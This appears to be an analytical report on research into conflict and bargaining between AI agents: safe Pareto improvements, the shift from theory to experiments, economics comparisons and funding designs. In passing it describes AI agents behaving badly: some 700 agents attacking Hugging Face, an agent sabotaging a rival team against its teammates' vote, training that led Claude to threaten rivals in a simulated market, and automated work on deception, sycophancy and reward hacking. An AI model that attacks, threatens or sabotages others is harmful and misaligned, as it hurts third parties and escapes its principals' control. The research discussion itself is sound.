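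Suppose an agent demands 60 percent from everyone, but would have demanded 50 if it had known that its counterpart would refuse the SPI. It satisfies the weaker rule and breaks the stricter one. If it meets a counterpart that refuses SPIs and insists on 45 percent, the demands add up to 105 percent and the agents clash. Without the SPI, the demands would have added up to 95 percent and the agents would have reached a deal, so in this case teaching one agent about SPIs caused the conflict.

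The lack of theory to resolve this uncertainty is already restricting experiments. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says that trying to stop models from ruling out SPIs could have large negative side effects, such as making models put off commitments that would have helped. This is one reason CLR limits its tests to clear-cut mistakes.

In one documented case, theorists also caught a problem early. One of the algorithms that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé published offers the other agent a fallback outcome unconditionally. Lukas Finnveden noticed that this gives the other agent little to lose by bargaining harder. CLR thinks the fix is simple but hasn't yet confirmed it formally. If nobody had been checking, a company might have built the flawed version into its agents. That is speculation, but finding the flaw on paper was less harmful than finding it in a negotiation would have been.

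### What counts as a collective agent?

When about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it wasn't clear whether they were one agent, a few coalitions or 700 individuals. Theorists need an answer before they can say who the parties to a bargain are, and most of the results above assume a given list of players.

Experimenters also need to know whether a team of AI agents counts as one agent or several. Suppose two companies each send a team of eight agents to negotiate, and one member sabotages the other team after its own teammates have voted against doing so. If the team is the agent, it has carried out a threat, but if each member is an agent, one member has defied the team, which kept its word. Two research groups could run the same test, count these episodes differently, and report very different rates of conflict for the same model.

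Halpern's grant and CAIF's 2026 joint call both cover this question, so it isn't completely neglected. The call also describes some existing definitions as infeasible to apply, so the lack of a usable one is fairly well documented. The misleading measurements are still a conjecture, though experiments on groups of agents are multiplying much faster than work on the definition.

### Who would carry on?

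Very few people work on the mathematics of AI conflict. Oesterheld is an author of six of the seven formal papers on programs and SPIs discussed in this section, not counting Tennenholtz's work from 2004. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé wrote the other. At least one successor has trained in the field. Sauerberg wrote two of these papers with Oesterheld and now mentors others. But with so few people in the field, there may be nobody to train the next theorists if people like Sauerberg leave.

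Some ideas have taken a long time to develop even with these people at work. Oesterheld presented early work on SPIs in 2017, and the first paper appeared in 2021. CLR's list of publications includes a 2019 post on commitment races by Daniel Kokotajlo. Seven years later, DiGiovanni wrote that he knew of no public work that precisely set out the argument for why an agent would rather not look at its rival's program. The cause of the delay is uncertain. More theorists might have closed the gap sooner, or the problem might have been hard.

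## How can one tell whether merit or incentives caused the move?

Both explanations predict more experiments, so the growth of experiments alone can't favour either. They differ on when researchers should have moved, how they should explain the move, what they should choose when nobody is pressing them, and whether AI companies should use the results:

| Test | If merit caused the move | If incentives caused the move |
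|---|---|---|
| Timing | Researchers move when models become worth studying | Researchers move when grants and jobs appear |
| Stated reasons | They say experiments teach them more, and still say so years later | They mention papers, jobs or reputation, or come to regret moving |
| Free choice | People with secure posts choose experiments too | People with secure posts stay with theory or return to it |
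| Uptake | Companies use the experiments to prevent harm | Experiments win papers and jobs but change little in practice |

Few people have worked on AI conflict, so most of the evidence comes from AI safety as a whole. Economics went through a similar change and has far better records.

### When did researchers move?

Language models improved at about the same time as AI safety jobs became more plentiful. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reportedly gained 100 million users within two months. According to the *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some MIRI staff more than they had expected. Someone who took up experiments in 2023 could have been responding to the models or to the companies that were hiring because of them.

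The effect of grants is easier to separate from that of the models. The 2026 dataset of 323 events in AI safety also tracks papers and funding. Between 2021 and 2024, Coefficient Giving's annual funding for technical safety fell from about $82 million to about $28 million, while the number of safety papers found by keyword search rose from 351 to 2,191 a year. Interpretability papers rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, although the dataset has only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability. Specialist groups were testing models for dangerous capabilities by 2022, but the dataset has no grants labelled for such evaluations until 2024.

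If grants had drawn people into experiments, the money should have come first, and mostly it didn't. That timing counts against grants as the main cause. But these figures leave out salaries at AI companies, and a theorist who took a well-paid experimental job at one would add to the number of experimental papers without appearing in any grant. So the timing can't show whether researchers moved because the models had improved or because the jobs were better.

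There is much less evidence for AI conflict research. CAIF was making grants by 2021, but its money went mainly to experiments only later, when language models had improved. This fits the merit account slightly better, because money was available before the move and CAIF's underspend in 2024 suggests that it didn't attract many strong applicants. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only 17 published grants.

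Some researchers turned to experiments before language models could have been the reason. MIRI shifted its main focus from theory to engineering-heavy research in 2017, three years before GPT-3, and Clifton and Riché ran their bargaining experiments in 2020 on small learning agents. Such work in AI conflict brought little reward at the time, so at least some people wanted experiments before the incentives were strong.

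### What reasons did they give?

The case for experiments was also published before ChatGPT was released. The blog post *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (August 2022) compares alignment research with fields that once lacked evidence, such as astronomy before telescopes and most of medicine before the twentieth century. It argues that such fields go through dramatic realignments and then settle into a new equilibrium.

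First-person accounts of leaving theory are rarer. One researcher, who had proved theorems about why AI systems might seek power, later wished they had stopped sooner. They found it implausible that anyone would later say alignment had been solved only because of that work. A colleague disagreed, partly because a formal NeurIPS paper was a good way to persuade machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard. The incentive account predicts the reverse of this case, in which merit was the reason for leaving theory and legibility was one reason for staying.

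MIRI gave up theory because Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored its Agent Foundations team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the team would leave, and then concentrated on communications and policy rather than experiments. Someone could agree with this decision and still think that theory teaches more than experiments.

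MIRI dropped the theory, but one of its employees, giving a personal opinion in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

Most of these statements are only weak evidence for merit. People rarely say they changed direction to get published more easily, so we would expect to hear mostly respectable reasons whether merit or incentives caused the move.

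Claims that a researcher is chasing easy papers usually come from someone else. According to one writer's summary, Yudkowsky thinks most safety researchers turn away from the hard problems and do predictable work that guarantees a paper. *Part 2*, a post about how the research culture of the online forum LessWrong affected its author, quotes this summary along with the idea that iterative experiments aren't enough for alignment. In that community, at least, a researcher could lose respect by choosing experiments, so some social incentives favoured theory.

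### When legibility is a good reason

Statements like CLR's are the hardest to interpret, because CLR wanted legible research to work with AI companies. Suppose a charity can prove a theorem that would be worth 10 if companies acted on it, or run an experiment that would be worth 5. Companies find the experiment easier to follow, so they have a 25 percent chance of acting on it, compared with 5 percent for the theorem. The expected values are 1.25 for the experiment and 0.5 for the theorem.

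A charity that cares only about preventing conflict and one that cares only about its reputation with companies should both run the experiment, and they could publish identical plans. In that case, seeking legibility is both a response to an incentive and a sound strategic judgement.

The two charities might still behave differently afterwards. The theorem becomes the better choice if its chance of being used rises above 12.5 percent, so the first charity has a reason to spend time explaining theory to companies. The second has much less reason to do so when it already has an experiment that impresses them. CLR's plan to write a pitch for SPIs is slight evidence that it shares the first charity's motive.

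People who favour experiments can also value them for their influence. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is sceptical of the Alignment Research Center's mathematical work but very excited about the centre's evaluations of AI models. It classes those evaluations as closer to governance because they help to buy time.

Being easy to check is also a scientific virtue. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is especially optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. Someone who prefers such research may be trying to avoid mistakes rather than win credit. But this preference should favour proofs as well as experiments, so it can't explain on its own why research moved away from bargaining theorems.

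### What do people choose when they are free to?

MIRI still had money when it dropped theory. According to a summary posted under *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), it had reserves for about two years, though its later funding was uncertain. Its leaders could have kept paying theorists for a while but chose not to. That favours merit as the reason for leaving theory, but it isn't evidence that experiments had merit.

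The theorists themselves chose differently, planning to continue their team's work independently. One member, abramdemski (2024), wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, after more than a month without a job, that they had no funding yet but were mostly taking a break from worrying about it and returning to the research they thought most important. Choosing this work without a job or funding is better evidence of sincere belief than a mission statement. However, people who have spent years on theory are likely to think it important and would also find it hard to retrain.

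Theory related to bargaining also continued elsewhere. *ALTER Israel 2024 Mid-Year Update* (2024) mentions work by MATS scholars on "infra-Bayesian haggling". Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to act when none of an agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. The update also expresses excitement about new funding from ARIA, so funding matters to theorists as well.

Established professors are a better test, because their jobs don't depend on the next grant. Conitzer, with several years of support for his lab, kept publishing theory but also co-wrote CoopEval, which tests language models. Halpern used his grant to work on a definition of intention. Conitzer's work on CoopEval suggests that experiments are not popular only because they help careers, and the fact that both men continued with theory suggests that it is still worthwhile. But these are two people, and CAIF chose to fund both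 partly for their theory.

### What do AI companies use?

Companies have used experimental results more than theoretical ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up on the persona research that CLR contributed to. The closest example involving conflict is Anthropic's decision to omit from Opus 4.8 some training that had led Claude to threaten rivals in a simulated market. No company is known to have adopted an SPI.

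This result favours the merit account, though less than it appears to. A company can only use research that its staff understand and trust, so uptake partly depends on how easy the research is to follow. Companies also have little use yet for theory about agents that nobody has built.

A general dislike of theory doesn't seem to have caused the move. Technology companies employ game theorists to work on advertising auctions. Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues found that much of the growth in other disciplines' citations to economics came from citations to empirical work, but that computer science and operations research drew mostly on economic theory. Computer scientists evidently use outside theory when it helps with a problem they already have.

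### The same change in economics

Hamermesh (2012), in *Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing*, classified 748 articles from three leading journals, taking one year from each decade. Pure theory made up about half of the articles in 1963 and rose slightly over the next 20 years. Then its share fell by two thirds:

| Kind of article | 1983 | 1993 | 2003 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure theory | 57.6% | 32.4% | 28.9% | 19.1% |
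| Theory with simulation | 4.0% | 7.3% | 11.1% | 8.8% |
| Empirical, existing data | 35.2% | 47.8% | 38.5% | 29.9% |
| Empirical, authors' own data | 2.4% | 8.8% | 17.8% | 34.0% |
| Experiments | 0.8% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 8.2% |

Backhouse and Cherrier (2017), in *The age of the applied economist*, point out that these figures show empirical work gaining prestige, not necessarily economists doing more of it. The change looks gentler in a larger sample. Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2017), in *Economic Research Evolves*, used machine learning to classify 134,892 papers from 80 journals. The empirical share was about 50 percent from 1980 to 1995 and a little over 60 percent by 2015. When they gave more weight to influential journals, the share rose from about one third in the early 1980s to over 55 percent.

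Economic theory kept growing in specialist journals. The *Journal of Economic Theory* published 64 papers in 1980 and 130 in 2014. Someone who read only the three leading journals would have thought that theory was disappearing, and a count of AI papers at the three big machine-learning conferences could mislead in the same way.

#### Data, computers and research designs

Hamermesh suggests that the internet made it easier for economists to assemble their own data. That helps to explain the later years, but about two thirds of the fall in pure theory came between 1983 and 1993, before the web was widely used. Articles using existing data made up half of what replaced it in that decade. Each year's sample has fewer than 150 articles, though, so the exact timing is uncertain.

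Cheaper computing, another popular explanation, may have been necessary, but it doesn't explain which methods gained prestige. In separate work on the history of computing in economics, Backhouse and Cherrier found no correlation between how much computing an approach needed and how much its prestige had risen since the 1970s.

Better research designs are the closest equivalent of the merit account. By the early 1980s, many economists believed that an investigator could get almost any result from the usual statistical methods. In 1991 Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used the fact that, under compulsory schooling laws, a child's date of birth can affect how many years they spend at school. By comparing otherwise similar children, they could estimate the effect of schooling without a model of how families decide.

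Such designs changed how economists used theory. For *Theory and Measurement*, Biddle and Hamermesh (2016) each read 512 empirical articles on microeconomics and judged whether they drew on a theoretical model. By their separate counts, 77 and 85 percent of the articles from the mid-1970s did, compared with 58 and 67 percent of those from 2007–08. They suggest that students who spend more time learning to find natural experiments have less time to learn modelling. So the use of theory can decline even if nobody has decided that it is worthless.

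#### Did the rewards come first?

Economics used to reward theory more than empirical work. In 1958 Morris Copeland complained that deductive exercises brought young economists quicker and surer recognition than empirical research did. A committee of the American Economic Association then asked young economists about creating a prize for applied work, and 32 of 35 were in favour, but the association never created it.

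Theory papers also drew more citations for a long time. The empirical share in influential journals began to rise steadily around 1985, but Angrist and colleagues found that empirical papers only caught up with theory in citations per paper around 2000. Among papers in the same field and journal, the gap closed earlier, in the late 1980s. Relative salaries changed little. Biddle and Hamermesh estimated that theorists earned roughly 10 percent more than comparable colleagues in the early 1980s and 6 percent more in 2007–08, although the later difference could be due to chance.

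These rewards mostly came after the change, which counts against a simple incentive account. But Hamermesh also suggests that editors of general journals may have published less theory because it had become too hard for most readers to follow. That would be a clear case of legibility affecting what gets published. Hamermesh offered his explanations as possibilities and didn't test them.

Established theorists in economics mostly stayed with theory. Hamermesh found 55 authors who had published at least one theoretical article and appeared in more than one of his sample years. Of these, 60 percent published only theory, 31 percent published theory first and empirical work later, and 9 percent did the reverse. Economics had enough theorists to sustain work on theory this way, but AI conflict research may not.

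#### Where the comparison fails

Angrist and colleagues found that economics changed mainly within fields. Labour economists, for example, kept studying work and wages but used more data. CLR made a similar change of method when it tested how models reason about SPIs. Its persona research was also a change of subject, so evidence that better methods drove the change in economics can't easily justify that shift.

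Economists also study something that lasts. In 1946 Richard Lester used evidence about the American minimum wage to challenge the standard theory of the firm. A national minimum imposed in 1940 had raised wages more in the South than in the North, yet employment had grown more in the South. Backhouse and Cherrier note that Milton Friedman's influential reply ignored this evidence, which closely resembled the natural experiment David Card and Alan Krueger used in 1994 to question the effects of minimum wages. Lester's evidence was still relevant half a century later because employers still hired people for wages.

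AI companies, by contrast, replace their models within months. If researchers today ignore a measurement like the truce rate in Anthropic's three-agent experiment, it probably won't be useful to anyone in 50 years.

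## Would AI assistance or different funding rules change the balance?

AI assistance makes both experiments and proofs easier, but it helps much less with deciding what is worth measuring or proving. It could help formal bargaining theory a lot once somebody has stated the problems precisely. Reserving a modest share of funding for theory looks cheap, and some evidence from medicine suggests that long-term funding without pressure for quick results produces more important work. Neither AI assistance nor different funding rules would help much without more people who want to do the research.

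### Cheap proofs

Coding agents helped experimenters first, because they could write the software for a bargaining experiment before they could prove a hard theorem. In 2026, AI began to prove hard theorems too. That August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems, in subjects ranging from group theory to lattice cryptography. Finding the solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000 in computation. The model then rewrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

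In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Within a day it withdrew three of them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Computer-checked proofs remove one obstacle for theorists, because a funder who can't follow a long proof about commitment no longer has to find someone who can. But the checker only shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. In the desert game, it could confirm that neither country loses as long as the delegates play equivalent games in the same way, but someone would still have to check whether any real AI system does so and whether the formal statement captures what the countries cared about.

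A proof checker also can't rank 722 manuscripts by importance. The research group Epoch AI faced this difficulty when it assembled a set of unsolved problems to track what AI can do in mathematics. Its *About FrontierMath* explains that the group relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort the problems into several tiers of significance. There are thousands of mathematicians to ask, but only a handful of people have an informed opinion about which theorem on commitment races would matter most.

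Mathematicians had also written down many problems before the models arrived. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Bargaining theorists couldn't list nearly that many. If AI makes proofs very easy to produce, the scarce skill in this field will be turning a vague worry about AI conflict into a statement that a person or an AI could prove.

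### Can AI choose what to work on?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They had a model write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was confident that one proposal was much better than the other. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with that researcher 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for random guessing.

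Skill at other work doesn't seem to help models much on this test. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The test has only 92 pairs, so a score can easily be off by ten points, which makes any ranking of the models unreliable. Still, the scores contrast sharply with what models achieved in mathematics that summer.

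The test may understate what models can do. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, and Fable 5 reached 69 percent on pairs written for different questions. A commenter on *TASTE* also calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

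Before any discussion or filtering, the human researchers' preferences matched one another's just 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance, even though every proposal was for an experiment and experiments are supposedly easy to judge. Baig and colleagues traced 17 percent of the disagreements to somebody misreading the proposal, 23 percent to different expectations about, for instance, how well a technique would generalise, and 21 percent to different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty.

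So experiments may become easy to judge mostly after somebody has run them, while a funder has to choose beforehand. Theory proposals might be even harder to judge, but the test didn't include any. It also left out the pairs that researchers felt unsure about, where a funder would most want help.

Models do much better when someone else has picked the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently models designed experiments to solve eight research tasks in AI development. The best model, Opus 5.5, could match the best human expert with less than half as much computing, although the advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times. In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models could design better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

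### Problems that already have a score

The most impressive automated safety research so far had clear targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to two days. Each agent would read the literature and the others' results, propose a training method, try it for about half an hour on one GPU, and receive a score.

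The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers had each spent up to eight hours developing ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost around $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

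None of the ten failures involves a second AI system with different goals. Chen and colleagues say that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. Most AI conflict research lacks benchmarks, so better testbeds would make it possible for automated researchers to work on conflict, in addition to the benefits CAIF and its partners gave in their joint call.

A poorly chosen score could do harm, though. If the agents were scored only on reducing collisions in the game of Chicken, they could get a perfect score by training a model to hold back every time. But any rival that noticed would demand every time and leave the model with a payoff of −1. Adding a second score for resisting exploitation would help, but someone would then have to decide how much risk of collision to accept to avoid being exploited. Julian Stastny and colleagues encountered the same trade-off in CLR's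 2021 experiments with small learning agents.

Automation will probably strengthen the streetlight effect at first, because it speeds up research that can already be scored. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul, a writer on the forum LessWrong, suggests more hopefully that if AI takes over tasks with a number to improve, people will be free to work out what could go wrong and which numbers are worth improving. That may happen at an organisation that values such work. Elsewhere, an experimenter who can now finish five papers a year instead of one would give up more papers by spending a year thinking about fairness.

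### What could bargaining theorists hand over?

Some of the open questions in CLR's agenda on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) already look suitable for AI. Lukas Finnveden found a flaw in a published bargaining algorithm, and CLR has a fix that it hasn't formally confirmed. A model that can prove research-level theorems might confirm it quickly. Models could also search for pairs of agents that would clash under a proposed rule for making commitments. This search is tedious for people, but its results are easy to verify.

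Whether agents need CLR's stricter rule on demands is a less suitable question for AI assistance, because somebody first has to say what the rule is supposed to achieve and what agents are likely to believe about each other. There is now at least a measure of how well models do this kind of reasoning, co-created by the SPI theorist Caspar Oesterheld. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) say they want models to get better at questions that neither an experiment nor a proof can settle, partly to avoid catastrophic cooperation failures.

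In the main part of their index, models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and their ratings are compared with those of experts. Two smaller parts test whether a model's beliefs are consistent and whether it can reason about decisions involving copies of itself or accurate predictions of its own behaviour. Opus 5 scored 73.6 on the whole index, where random guessing would score 0 and the highest realistic score is about 91. Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the decision-theory questions correctly.

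That is encouraging for researchers who worry about copies of one model making the same bad choice. But the decision-theory questions are multiple-choice with known answers, and Emery Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so the main score largely measures agreement with one researcher. Rating a written argument is also easier than noticing that a whole approach is based on the wrong idea, as DiGiovanni thinks may be true of work based on equilibrium.

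Relying on models before they can do this well is dangerous. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that so much of alignment research is hard to supervise that automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice, which would create false confidence. In bargaining theory, such an error could easily be in an assumption, and a computer-checked proof based on that assumption would make it look more trustworthy than it is.

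### Long funding in medicine

*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, is the best-known study of patient funding. It compares two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The National Institutes of Health mostly funds specific projects for three to five years, and may end a scientist's funding abruptly if the project disappoints. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints scientists for five years, lets them change direction, reviews them fairly leniently the first time, and phases out funding for those it doesn't renew.

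Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards but worked mainly under the usual grants. HHMI appointees published 39 percent more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and 96 percent more papers that were among the most cited 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. Their research moved into newer topics too.

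HHMI tries to choose people who are about to do great work, so its appointees might have done better even without the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the award winners whose earlier careers looked most like those of the appointees, and compared each scientist's output before and after the appointment. This can't correct for what the selectors knew beyond the record, such as a promising unpublished result. The appointees' extra failures are some evidence against pure selection, because if HHMI had simply picked better scientists, they should have failed less often. HHMI also provided generous money and prestige, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from its patience.

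A laboratory experiment by Florian Ederer and Manso, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), avoids the selection problem by randomly assigning people to different pay schemes for running a simulated lemonade stand. People whose pay depended only on profits in the second half explored more and were more likely to find the best strategy than those who earned a share of profits throughout or a fixed wage. Running a simulated lemonade stand for an hour is very different from doing research for five years, but the two studies point in the same direction.

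Neither is about theory. Most of the HHMI scientists ran experiments, so the finding is that patient funding helps people take risks, whatever their method. Such funding probably matters more for a bargaining theorist than for someone testing chatbots, because the theorist may need all of a two-year CAIF grant to discover that a theorem is false.

### Reserving money for theory

A funder could address theory's disadvantage in the earlier funding model by reserving part of its budget for theory. If the funder in that model still made 145 grants but gave 36 of them to theory instead of 13, the total expected value of its grants would fall by only about 2 percent, because the experiments it gave up were only slightly more promising than the theory that replaced them. If it reserved half the grants for theory, the loss would be about 10 percent.

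These figures assume a pool of 1,000 theory proposals. In a small field, a funder might have to accept weak ones to spend the money. CAIF's unspent budget in 2024 suggests this is a serious risk. But UK AISI's success in attracting economists suggests a funder can enlarge the pool by advertising beyond its usual applicants. Letting funders carry unspent money over to the next year would also remove the pressure to fund weak proposals.

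Reserving money for theory also changes how people describe their work. An experimenter could add a short model to a study of chatbots and call the study theory. And if theory is less valuable on average, the funder would still have to pay for it. A fixed trial of perhaps five years would limit that loss, though it might be too short to show whether the theory had been useful.

Some funders have tried a partial lottery instead, removing the weak proposals and drawing the winners at random from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand does this for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of applicants. Of the respondents, 63 percent accepted a lottery for these grants but only 40 percent wanted one for other kinds.

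A lottery mainly addresses reviewers' prejudice against unfamiliar work, and it spares them fine distinctions they can't make reliably. But it is an inefficient way to support theory. If the funder in the model drew its 145 winners from all the proposals with an estimated value of at least 0.5, about 45 would be theory, but the expected value of its grants would fall by about a third. Reserving 45 grants for the most promising theory proposals would reduce the expected value by about 3 percent. A lottery makes more sense for choosing among theory proposals that reviewers can't tell apart, though it can't help a proposal they have already rejected for being strange.

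### Paying for results or for people

Prizes seem attractive because the funder pays nothing for theory that fails. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows, even when its answers are hard to check. According to its *ELK prize results* (2022), it received 197 proposals, awarded 32 of them between $5,000 and $20,000 each, and paid out $274,000 in total, including smaller awards. A proposal could win without being a complete solution, and the centre judged it partly by whether anyone could think of a case in which it would fail.

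Prizes for counterexamples would suit bargaining theory. One person could propose a rule for making commitments, and others could win money by describing two reasonable agents that would still end up in conflict under it. But such prizes reward results that are easy to recognise, so the questions whose answers are hardest to judge would stay as neglected as before. Prizes also move the risk from the funder to researchers, and a theorist who needs to pay rent can't work for two years in the hope of winning.

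AI makes conventional prizes less useful. If a bargaining problem is stated precisely enough for a judge to recognise a solution, a model may soon be able to solve it for less than the prize money. It might then be better to spend the money on rewarding people who state problems well, but a judge would have to decide which problems matter, which was the original difficulty.

Funding people for several years addresses short deadlines and the pressure to show measurable results. CAIF's support for Conitzer's lab worked much like this. But a bad funding choice also lasts longer. A talented theorist could spend five years proving elegant results about agents that nobody ever builds, and a funder that promised freedom would have little basis for objecting.

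Funders also tend to choose people who already have a reputation. In a field this small, the experts who could assess a theorist's record are likely to be that theorist's co-authors or former students. Including outside economists in the review would reduce this problem, although they might not know which assumptions make sense for AI systems. Long fellowships for doctoral students would spread the money more widely but lead to more failures.

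### Putting theorists and experimenters together

Joint teams address a different cause, which is that outsiders find theorists' results hard to judge until somebody connects them with observations. CAIF and its partners already favour such combinations in their 2026 call. A good project would test the desert proof's assumption that delegates play equivalent games alike. If models don't, the theorist learns which assumption to weaken, and the experimenter has a result with a clear meaning for AI conflict.

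Pairing a theorist with an experimenter requires a second salary, computing, and time for them to learn each other's methods. The main danger is that the theorist ends up explaining the experimenter's data. The first questions the project would then drop are those about binding commitments, which nobody can yet test on real agents. A funder could guard against this by giving the theorist a separate budget and judging the theoretical work on its own, but that would bring back the difficulty of judging theory.

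Coding agents may make some of these teams unnecessary. A theorist who can't program can now ask an agent to rename the options in a game, run it a few thousand times on several models and report how often the choices change. That makes it harder to justify hiring a second person for a simple test, and it gives funders more reason to save joint grants for experiments on the scale of *Worse Together*.
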